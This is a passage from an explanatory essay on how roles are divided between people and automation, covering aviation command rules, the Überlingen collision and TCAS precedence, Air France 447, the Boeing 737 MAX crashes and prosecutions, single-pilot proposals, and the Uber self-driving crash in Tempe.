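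Handling unexpected events can itself be an assigned role. One of the eight blocks of work that Ijtsma and colleagues assigned was managing abnormal situations, such as an aircraft with a medical emergency asking to land first. The designers could not have listed every such situation, but they could decide in advance whether the controller or the crews would take charge. The waterworks could do the same with a single rule. If anything happens that the table does not cover, such as a chemical spill upstream, the operator may shut off the supply without asking, the program stops changing the dose, and the engineer on call takes command. The engineer must first announce the takeover aloud and hear the operator confirm it, much as pilots do when they exchange control of an aircraft.

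Such a rule can still fail if nobody recognises that the situation is abnormal, and an error like the dirty sensor looks normal until people fall ill. Managers also have to mean it when they say that the operator may shut off the supply. If they reprimand an operator for leaving the town without water over a false alarm, the next one will hesitate, and Woods's double bind will return even though the rule hasn't changed.

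## Aviation rules for who has control

Before an airliner leaves the gate, its pilots know who is in command, who will fly, who will monitor, and what to say when they swap those jobs. Few industries settle roles so thoroughly in advance, and accident investigators have recorded in detail how the rules work and fail.

### Command, flying and monitoring

The *pilot in command* has the final say over the aircraft, whoever is at the controls. US rules let this pilot break other flying rules as far as an emergency requires. Final authority prevents deadlock when two pilots disagree, for example about whether to divert, and it stops an airline manager on the ground from overruling them. It fails when the pilot in command is wrong and nobody objects strongly enough, or when that pilot lacks the information to choose well.

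The *pilot flying* controls the aircraft's path, either by hand or through the autopilot. The *pilot monitoring*, called the pilot not flying in older documents, checks that path, usually handles the radio, and speaks up about errors. The captain and the copilot can each do either job. The split is meant to prevent accidents like the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet, whose crew were so busy with a faulty landing-gear light that nobody noticed the aircraft descending into the Everglades. The split fails when the monitoring pilot has too much else to do or is reluctant to correct a senior colleague.

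Pilots hand over control aloud. One says "you have control" and the other answers "I have control", so that they don't both steer or each assume the other is steering. This fails if a pilot skips it, as one on Air France 447 did when he took back control without a word. Even a correct handover transfers only the controls, so the pilot who takes over may not know what is happening.

### The Überlingen collision

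Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. The planes collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

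Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks the transponders of nearby aircraft. It first warns the crew of traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots must then fly the manoeuvre themselves.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
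|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledge it |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear them |
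| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when the advisory to climb came. The pilot flying sat on the left, supervised by an instructor in the right-hand seat. The airline's documents listed the pilot flying as pilot in command, but the Russian aviation ministry's documents listed the instructor. The BFU concluded that the pilot in command was the instructor, who was also the monitoring pilot.

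The one person who seems to have understood the advisory was a copilot sitting behind them, who had no duties on that flight. The copilot pointed out, "It says climb." The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" and repeated the system's advice when the system advised a faster climb, but nobody pursued the point. The chain of command had settled the disagreement within seconds, as it should, but the decision was wrong.

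Monitoring also failed. The controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. The instructor apparently searched the wrong part of the sky, and did not warn the pilot flying that they were approaching the altitude the controller had assigned.

The copilot had been flying the Boeing and, to go to the lavatory, handed control to the captain 26 seconds before the advisory. The captain confirmed the exchange one second later, in line with the procedure. But for about 40 seconds the captain was alone at the controls and had to do both pilots' jobs. The captain followed the advisory promptly, and the crew reported it to Zurich 23 seconds after it came, when the copilot was back and the radio frequency was free. The BFU judged that the crew had responded correctly.

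The two aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. TCAS could reverse its advice during an encounter, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS did not reverse its advice.

### What the guidance said, and who was watching

The written guidance makes the instructor's choice easier to understand. The Tupolev's manual described keeping a lookout and obeying air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions, but elsewhere prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. In its guide, the TCAS manufacturer called the system a "backup" to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow advisories that conflicted with their clearance.

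The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, had not settled the matter clearly either. Its operating procedures left pilots in command "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. ICAO (2002) pointed out in a letter to governments after the crash that its 1997 training guidance had already told pilots to follow the advisory if a controller contradicted it. But pilots could read several other documents without finding the correct instruction.

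The controller was in an equally poor position. The only other controller on duty had gone to rest, an unofficial practice that managers had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was working at two screens on two radio frequencies, preoccupied with a delayed Airbus approaching another airport, and did not realise that technicians had switched the radar to a reduced mode without visual conflict warnings. The main telephone lines were off and the backup was faulty. To keep the required distance between the aircraft, the controller would have had to act at least a minute earlier.

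Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich eleven times. Regulations required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own airspace. This rule normally protects pilots from contradictory instructions, but here it prevented the controllers who had noticed the danger from acting on it. The BFU did not fault them. It thought a warning on the emergency frequency would have caused confusion and very probably would not have prevented the collision.

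### Giving the machine precedence

ICAO reviewed its rules after investigators issued a report dated 12 July 2002 on a near-collision over Japan in January 2001. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) reports that in this case, too, a controller's instruction had conflicted with an advisory and a crew had manoeuvred the wrong way. The amended procedures took effect in November 2003, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004).

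Under the new wording, pilots must follow an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO kept an exception for cases where compliance would endanger the aircraft, and gave precedence to warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground. Crews therefore have an order of priority to follow and don't have to compare two instructions with half a minute left.

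There are good reasons to give TCAS priority over the controller in this situation. The controller may not know that an advisory exists, and cannot see that it is coordinated with one in the other aircraft. TCAS also has more recent information. It recalculated the time to the closest approach every second, while the Zurich display updated the aircraft's positions every 12 seconds. When the controller told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet, the Boeing had already descended about 400 feet.

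The change limits the commander's authority only where the commander is unlikely to make a better decision than the machine. The BFU accepted the principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but noted that in such an encounter the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". This applies the earlier principle that authority should not exceed ability.

The controller's responsibility also changes, under a rule that predates the collision. Once an aircraft leaves its assigned path to follow an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. After a crew report the manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change their path, but should still tell them about other traffic where appropriate. The controller becomes responsible again when they acknowledge that the aircraft has resumed its clearance,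 or when the crew acknowledge a new one.

This rule could not help at Überlingen because the controller never heard the Boeing crew's report and did not know that responsibility had shifted. The BFU recommended that ICAO develop a way for aircraft to send advisories to controllers automatically.

Under a 2001 US advisory circular, a crew that doesn't respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility" for safety. This was clearer than most guidance of the time, but it did not apply to either aircraft at Überlingen.

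The amended rule has worked as intended in at least some encounters. EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic management organisation, described one in which a controller told an Airbus to descend and a Boeing to climb, while TCAS advised each to do the opposite. Both crews followed TCAS and passed 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles horizontally. The controller acknowledged their reports and gave no further instructions.

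### Who was prosecuted

The BFU's report states that its purpose is not to assign blame. It lists the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent as causes, but also the contradictory international rules and the management of the night shift. Swissinfo's headline, *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*, mentioned only the people closest to the event, as Elish would predict.

After the 2002 Überlingen mid-air collision, Swiss prosecutors charged eight employees of Skyguide, the company responsible for air traffic control in Zurich. In 2007 a court convicted four of them of negligent homicide, giving three managers suspended prison sentences and the fourth person a fine. The controller was not among the defendants because a man who lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed him in February 2004. A Swiss court convicted that man of the killing.

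Nobody knows whether prosecutors would have charged the controller had he lived, so his case doesn't show that clear rules protected him. After the Japanese near-collision, prosecutors charged a trainee controller and the supervisor. The trial court acquitted both, but a higher court convicted them and gave them suspended sentences, which Japan's Supreme Court upheld in 2010.

### Whether pilots follow advisories

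A rule of precedence is useful only if crews obey it. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and included 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

Drozdowski and Michalski reported in *What's Going On Up There?*, an article for a wider audience, that crews followed only 38 per cent of advisories and ignored or flew opposite to 58 per cent. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international pilots' and controllers' federations (IFALPA and IFATCA), put the share flown in the opposite direction at 34 per cent.

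These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because eight seconds is a tight deadline. The standard model allows a pilot five seconds to react. An aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute, so a pilot who responded correctly could miss the deadline by 0.1 seconds. If the aircraft was climbing at 1,500 feet a minute when the advisory came, the change would take about 11 seconds, including reaction time. Some of the "opposite" responses may therefore have been correct responses still in progress. The radar data also updated only every four seconds, which made the timing less precise.

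Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method that accounted for reaction time and the aircraft's starting movement. Compliance was also markedly better at 12 seconds, although crews still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30 per cent, however long the instructions lasted, and that crews did the opposite in up to 22 per cent of cases.

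Incorrect responses to advisories matter even though very few end in a collision, because the vertical distance between aircraft grew when crews followed advisories correctly and shrank when they did not. But in 84 per cent of the encounters only one aircraft received an advisory, so most were unlike Überlingen, where each crew's safety depended on the other following its advisory.

The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply, so it cannot show how often they chose a controller's instruction over the machine's, which is the mistake that ICAO's rule addresses. It also did not compare its results with the years before 2003, so it does not establish whether the rule helped. An earlier survey of pilots suggested that they failed to follow about 11 per cent of advisories, a much lower figure, but pilots may not notice or report a response that was too slow.

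Lack of practice is a plausible cause. The radar data contain roughly one initial advisory for every 7,200 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year might receive one about every nine years. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5 per cent of pilots in events where the crew did not follow an advisory had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Training covered less common advisories, such as those that require one aircraft to cross the other's altitude, only about 30 per cent of the time. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator.

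Fear of blame may also delay a response. Even before the collision, the manufacturer's guide warned that pilots might hesitate because of their clearance or "fear of later scrutiny by authorities". An explicit rule on which instruction takes precedence does not make the manoeuvre more familiar, but it should reduce that fear because a pilot who leaves an assigned altitude can cite it.

Another remedy is to have the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Airbus offers a function that connects TCAS to the autopilot and to the guidance on the pilots' displays. With the autopilot engaged, the aircraft can follow the advisory while the pilots monitor it. This should help with slow or weak pilot responses, but the crew still need to know when they may intervene, and the rule against manoeuvring in the direction opposite to the advisory still applies.

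### One pilot in the cruise

European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet, but manufacturers have proposed that automation take over some of the second pilot's work. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so airlines could carry fewer pilots on long flights. *Single-pilot operations*, a more radical concept, could leave one pilot in charge for the whole flight.

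In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the cruise proposal for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Under the proposal, one pilot would be alone at the controls for 120 to 150 minutes. Existing rules allow a pilot to take a "controlled rest" in the cockpit for at most 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover before taking control.

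The longer absence makes it harder to hand control over and back. Before the rest, the pilots would review the aircraft's condition, the route ahead and what to do if something failed. Afterwards, the pilot who had stayed awake would explain what had happened, and the two would divide the tasks again. In an emergency they would have to do this quickly, with one pilot just awake and the other already busy. Crews in a simulator experiment reported difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest.

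That experiment found no effect of sleepiness on the crews' performance, but earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. At Überlingen, the collision came 36 seconds after the first advisory. A sleeping colleague could not have helped in that time, so the pilot who was awake would have to handle such an event alone.

The recovery period after waking also complicates command. Most participants in another set of simulator tests had trouble observing this period, and they thought it especially unrealistic to expect the pilot in command to stay passive during a failure. The pilot with final authority could therefore be awake but not yet fit to use it. An airline could give command to the pilot at the controls until the other had recovered, but both would have to know exactly when command returned.

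Machines would take over several monitoring duties. Today each pilot can notice if the other has collapsed or made a mistake. A pilot flying alone would need equipment to detect incapacitation, automation to reduce the workload, and perhaps help from the ground. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* also lists awareness of security threats and autonomous safety backups among the things cockpits would need first.

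A machine would then monitor a person, partly reversing the usual arrangement. If the detector missed that the pilot was unconscious, someone other than the pilot would have to answer for the failure. Rutten and colleagues could not estimate how well the handover support systems would work, because manufacturers had not provided the details.

EASA concluded in June 2025 that, with current cockpits, safety equivalent to a two-pilot crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). It did not conclude that one pilot could never be safe enough, but it wanted more research and new technology before going further. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, welcomed the result, FLYER reports. Pilots have an interest in keeping their jobs, but their safety objections may still be valid.

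By late 2026, Europe had not adopted a rule permitting single-pilot cruise on large airliners. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was moving towards specific requirements for cockpit AI systems. Approving equipment would not in itself allow an airline to remove a pilot.

That autumn, the US Federal Aviation Administration withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the earlier rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later its administrator, Bryan Bedford, supported looking for an alternative. *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026) describes one possible route, a supplemental type certificate, which would approve single-pilot flying through a modification to the aircraft's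 certified design.

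## Pilots as the backup for failed automation

On a long flight the autopilot does most of the flying, and the pilots take over when it disconnects or malfunctions. Manufacturers rely on this when they rate how dangerous a fault would be. If they assume the crew will notice and correct the fault, they can rate it as less severe, and the regulator may then accept a design it would otherwise have questioned. In three crashes, of an Airbus A330 in 2009 and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, the crews did not respond as the manufacturers had assumed, and 574 people died.

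### Air France 447

Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board, including a captain and two copilots. About three and a half hours later the captain went to rest. The copilot in the right seat was flying and the one in the left seat was monitoring. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed the next few minutes from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed in 2011.

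An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face into the oncoming air. Ice crystals blocked the probes, the speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also switched to a mode without their usual stall protection. A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep, and it then loses much of its lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

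| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The right-seat copilot says "I have the controls" and begins to pull the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The left-seat copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 45 seconds | The left-seat copilot starts calling the captain |
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins, and the right-seat copilot sets full thrust and pulls the nose up |
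| 92 seconds | The left-seat copilot takes control, and the right-seat copilot takes it back almost at once |
| 97 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recording ends |

The original fault lasted about a minute. By then the aircraft had climbed from 35,000 feet towards 38,000, losing speed, and had entered a stall that lasted until it hit the sea.

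Some of the confusion was over who was in charge. The captain had only implied that the right-seat copilot was his relief, in a conversation before the left-seat copilot woke up. The right-seat copilot had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, while the left-seat copilot had 4,479 and a management job at the airline's operations centre. The BEA thought both men probably understood the arrangement, but within seconds of the disconnection the left-seat copilot was leading, although nobody had transferred command to him. He noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The right-seat copilot agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing, and the left-seat copilot went back to looking for the cause of the failure. Each pilot steered with a small sidestick that the other could not easily see. Near the end, both were moving their sticks at the same time.

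The stall warning made matters worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and the warning stopped, even though the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the right-seat copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose back up, which silenced the warning.

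### What the crew did, and what they could have done

The crew made serious mistakes. The right-seat copilot pulled up too hard for that altitude and kept pulling up. Both copilots recognised that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which would have had them set a suitable nose angle and engine thrust. Neither mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

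They had very little preparation for this. Neither had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Their simulator exercises on stalls were at about 10,000 feet, and they knew that the warning was coming. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but it involved no fault messages. Over the Atlantic, messages appeared in rapid succession. The flight computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but they displayed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could make a pilot fear flying too fast and raise the nose.

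A pair of guidance bars, which show the pilot where to point the nose, also vanished and came back several times. When the stall warning began, the bars were indicating a slight climb. The BEA thought the right-seat copilot had probably tried to follow them.

Two of this crew's failures look normal for airline pilots of the time. In the other cases the BEA studied where crews lost their speed readings in the cruise, none performed the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it was irrelevant. But those aircraft stayed close to their intended paths, while this one went into a prolonged climb. The investigators found that climb much harder to explain than the first startled pull on the stick. They suggested several reasons, including stress, fixation on keeping the wings level, and the copilot's wish, expressed earlier, to climb out of the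 cloud.

The earlier incidents had also reassured the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators, because no aircraft had come to much harm. They concentrated on the probes and assumed that the written procedure would cover the remaining risk, and nobody investigated why crews kept failing to use the procedure. Air France fitted the first of its aircraft with an improved model of probe on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

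The BEA concluded more generally that safety planning had assumed a crew would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. On this flight, the failure to steady the aircraft also prevented the diagnosis, so two safeguards that seemed separate in the planning failed together. The iced probes that disabled the autopilot also deprived the pilots of the readings they needed to take over from it.

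### From the pilots to the companies

Safety investigators do not assign legal blame, but people who wanted to blame the pilots could find plenty of support in the report. Its summary of the accident lists six events, of which the first is the loss of consistent speed readings and the other five are things the crew did wrong or failed to do. The list of explanations that follows is mostly about training, displays and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. Anyone who read only the list of events would get the account of the crash that Elish criticised, which blames the crew and finds no fault with the machine.

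Investigating judges dropped the criminal case against Air France and Airbus in 2019, an appeal court revived it in 2021, and a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter in April 2023. According to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), the judge listed four negligent acts by Airbus and one by Air France, but said that "a probable causal link isn't sufficient" for a conviction. Both companies remained liable for civil damages. Prosecutors had told the court that the evidence was too weak to establish guilt, but they appealed ten days after the verdict.

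On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). The court fined each company the maximum of 225,000 euros. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that this equals a few minutes of either company's revenue.

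The court's list of faults, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), has four entries for Airbus:

- It did not provide a message explaining the source of the failure in the first seconds.
- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident.
- It rated the loss of airspeed as "major" when it should have been "hazardous".
- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew about icing.

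Air France's two faults were that it had not trained its crews for what happened on this flight and had made poor use of reports from crews who had the same problem in 2008 and 2009. The court held that each of the six faults had certainly but indirectly contributed to the deaths.

The two courts therefore agreed that the companies had been negligent but disagreed about whether that negligence caused the crash. Causation is hard to judge here because it depends on whether something would have gone differently without each fault. A clear message would probably have helped, but this crew also ignored a very clear stall warning. The argument about the rating is perhaps stronger, because the court held that a "hazardous" rating would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft. Grounding it would have prevented the crash, but someone would still have had to decide to do so.

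The BEA and the Cour d'appel de Paris differed on how long the crew had to use a stall recovery procedure. The BEA thought it was "doubtless already too late" to recover once the captain had returned, at about 35,000 feet, so a procedure could have saved the flight only if one of the copilots had used it within about 50 seconds of the stall warning. The court cited experts who believed that the aircraft was still recoverable at that height, which would have given the copilots more time and allowed the captain to use the procedure too.

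The court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", but according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash*, it did not rule out pilot errors and found that the crew had not been sufficiently prepared for an "extremely complex failure". It rejected the companies' argument that the pilots' errors broke the chain of causation. In the terms used earlier, the pilots kept some causal responsibility while the companies took all of the criminal liability. Both can be true if the companies had put the pilots in a role that they could not perform.

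The companies deny criminal liability and blame pilot error. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' position at the first trial. Air France made a similar point (Newsday, 2026). Several lawyers and judges saw no crime in the same evidence, which is a fair reason to doubt that the causal link was certain, though it is not an argument about the crash itself. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law and could order another full trial. No decision had appeared by early December 2026.

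France's main airline pilots' union, SNPL, which had joined the case as a civil party, welcomed the conviction and argued in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) that the crash could not be reduced to an isolated human error. The head of the French victims' association said that the ruling had "rehabilitated" the dead pilots. But the ruling came seventeen years after the crash, and many people will have made up their minds about the pilots long before. The case cannot show how a court would have treated the pilots if they had lived, because only the companies were on trial.

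A second French ruling followed in September 2026, when a Paris criminal court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair over the 2014 crash of an Air Algérie flight in Mali, which killed 116 people. allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026) reports that the judges found Swiftair's negligence in training the crew had certainly contributed to the accident. They imposed the maximum fine of 225,000 euros. A Spanish court had earlier dismissed a case over the same crash. The two French rulings give an airline that flies to France good reason to ask whether its crews could handle the failures it expects them to handle, although they do not establish a settled doctrine.

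### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of Air France 447 had to take over after the automation switched itself off, whereas the pilots of the two 737 MAX aircraft had to stop automation that was pushing the nose down. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

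MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and pushed the nose down when the reading was high. A pilot could reverse this with a switch on the control wheel, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. On both accident flights the left sensor gave a false high reading. Lion Air 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

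Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake and rated this hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic", according to the US safety board's report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019). Airbus had given the loss of airspeed the same rating. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway tail, which includes switching off the tail's electric motor and then adjusting the tail by hand. US guidance allowed all these assumptions.

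But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which issued that guidance, did not clearly instruct manufacturers to test the assumptions against everything else that might be happening in the cockpit. In its simulator, Boeing moved the tail as MCAS would and assessed how pilots coped, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the nose drop. They did not have a vibrating control column warning them of a stall, or alerts that the speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The accident crews had all of these at once, because the faulty sensor triggered both MCAS and the warnings.

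A US House committee that investigated the aircraft reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed an "immediate" response would come within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

Pilots also had no description of MCAS to refer to, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's approval. Boeing reasoned that the software would act only far outside normal flight and that a pilot who faced a runaway stabilizer would not need to know the cause.

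One crew did cope, which gives this some support. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with the same false reading, the pilots noticed that the tail was moving by itself and switched off the motor. When they switched it on again, the problem returned, so they switched it off and adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. But MCAS had already acted several times before they first switched off the motor, and they had a third, off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help. The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights, including this one, responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

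The next crew did not benefit from their discovery. The earlier captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but Indonesian investigators later found that the vibrating column and the procedure that had saved the flight were missing from the log. On the accident flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but their last few corrections were too small.

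The Ethiopian crew had more information than the Lion Air crew, because nine days after the Lion Air crash the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual. It described the effects of a false sensor reading and included instructions to turn off the motor and leave it off. The crew turned it off soon after the second MCAS activation, but the tail was still tilted, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the aircraft level. With the motor off, they could move the tail only by turning a wheel by hand, and the first officer reported that it was not working. The wheel becomes much harder to turn at high speed, and the crew had left the engines at take-off power. The flight data show brief movements of the tail about 32 seconds before impact, consistent with the motor being on again, and MCAS then activated for the last time.

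Those pilots did not follow the instruction to leave the motor off, and they let the aircraft go too fast. A report judging them would have to weigh both. The safety board was instead examining how regulators approve designs, and its chairman stressed that it had not analysed the crews' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

### The cases against Boeing and Mark Forkner

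Unlike the French case against Air France and Airbus, which was about causing deaths, the US case against Boeing was about deception. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to postpone and eventually drop the prosecution in return for reforms and $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. The agreement attributed the deception to two of Boeing's technical pilots and stated that senior managers had not facilitated it.

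One of the two was Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the MAX. In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to work at lower speeds, and Forkner asked the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the manual. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, alleging that he had concealed the extension. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about it and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. Forkner was not an operator, so he does not fit Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone, but his lawyers' complaint is similar. Many people at Boeing and the FAA helped design and approve the system, and he was the only one to stand trial.

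The case against Boeing lasted longer. In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms of the plea. The department then made a new agreement not to prosecute, worth about 1.1 billion dollars, although many of the victims' families objected. The judge criticised the new agreement but dismissed the charge in November 2025. Boeing paid far more than Air France and Airbus, but it was not convicted, and no criminal court decided whether its assumptions about pilots had caused the crashes.

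### What a backup needs

A pilot can act as a backup only with all four of the right information, enough time, relevant training and working controls. The Air France 447 crew lacked the right information and relevant training, and arguably enough time. The Ethiopian crew had better information than the Lion Air crew, but once they had turned off the motor, they had no usable way to move the tail.

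Designers cannot check these conditions one at a time, because a single fault can remove several of them. A false sensor reading activated MCAS and also set off multiple misleading alerts, which lengthened the time the pilots needed to respond. The only convincing check is to simulate the fault from its actual source, with every alert it would produce, and observe ordinary crews who are not expecting it. The slower crews' response times matter most, since those crews will also fly the aircraft.

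The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX with all possible alerts taken into account, have other manufacturers do the same for their aircraft, and ask foreign regulators to consider the same step. It also asked the FAA to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to write them into its rules. The last two recommendations concerned systems that would show pilots which action to take first when many alerts sound together.

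A joint FAA and industry study had already reported in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. In 2012 the BEA observed that there was no method for verifying whether a training programme was adequate, although certification depends on pilots having completed one. It also recommended that European regulators study a dedicated warning for failures like the one on Air France 447. That recommendation was closed in February 2019, a month before the Ethiopian crash, with the response rated "partially adequate".

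More training is only a partial remedy. The BEA acknowledged that airspeed readings can fail in too many ways for pilots to rehearse them all, and a simulator session they expect cannot reproduce the shock of a real failure. Training works better for a simple response that suits many faults, such as holding a known nose angle and thrust while working out what is wrong.

Pilots have also succeeded as the backup. Some crews lost their airspeed readings before 2009 and landed safely, and one crew got the Lion Air aircraft to its destination. The three crashes therefore don't show that pilots make poor backups. Investigators study successful recoveries much less than crashes, so nobody knows how often pilots make up for a bad design. But a manufacturer cannot treat those recoveries as proof that the next crew will manage. If tests show that some crews need ten seconds to respond and the design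 allows four, the manufacturer has to change the design, for example by having the software compare both sensors before it moves the tail.

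## People who supervise self-driving cars

The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes between the autopilot's disconnection and the crash. Someone supervising a self-driving car may have two seconds to act, often after a long stretch when nothing happened. The car's design determines whether that person has to be watching.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2 the car may help with steering, speed and braking, but a person must watch the road all the time. At Level 3 the system monitors the road while it is on, and the person must be ready to take over when it signals. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. Level 4 works only in certain places or conditions, and Level 5 works anywhere.

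The levels describe what a finished design is meant to do, which can mislead people about cars still being tested. Uber intended its system to reach Level 4, but it was unfinished, so the operator had to watch the road as closely as the driver of a Level 2 Tesla.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator was Rafaela Vasquez. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

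| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 | Vehicle again |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane, so the system plans to steer around it |
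| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path. The system recognises an emergency and holds off braking |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez begins to steer, at 39 mph |

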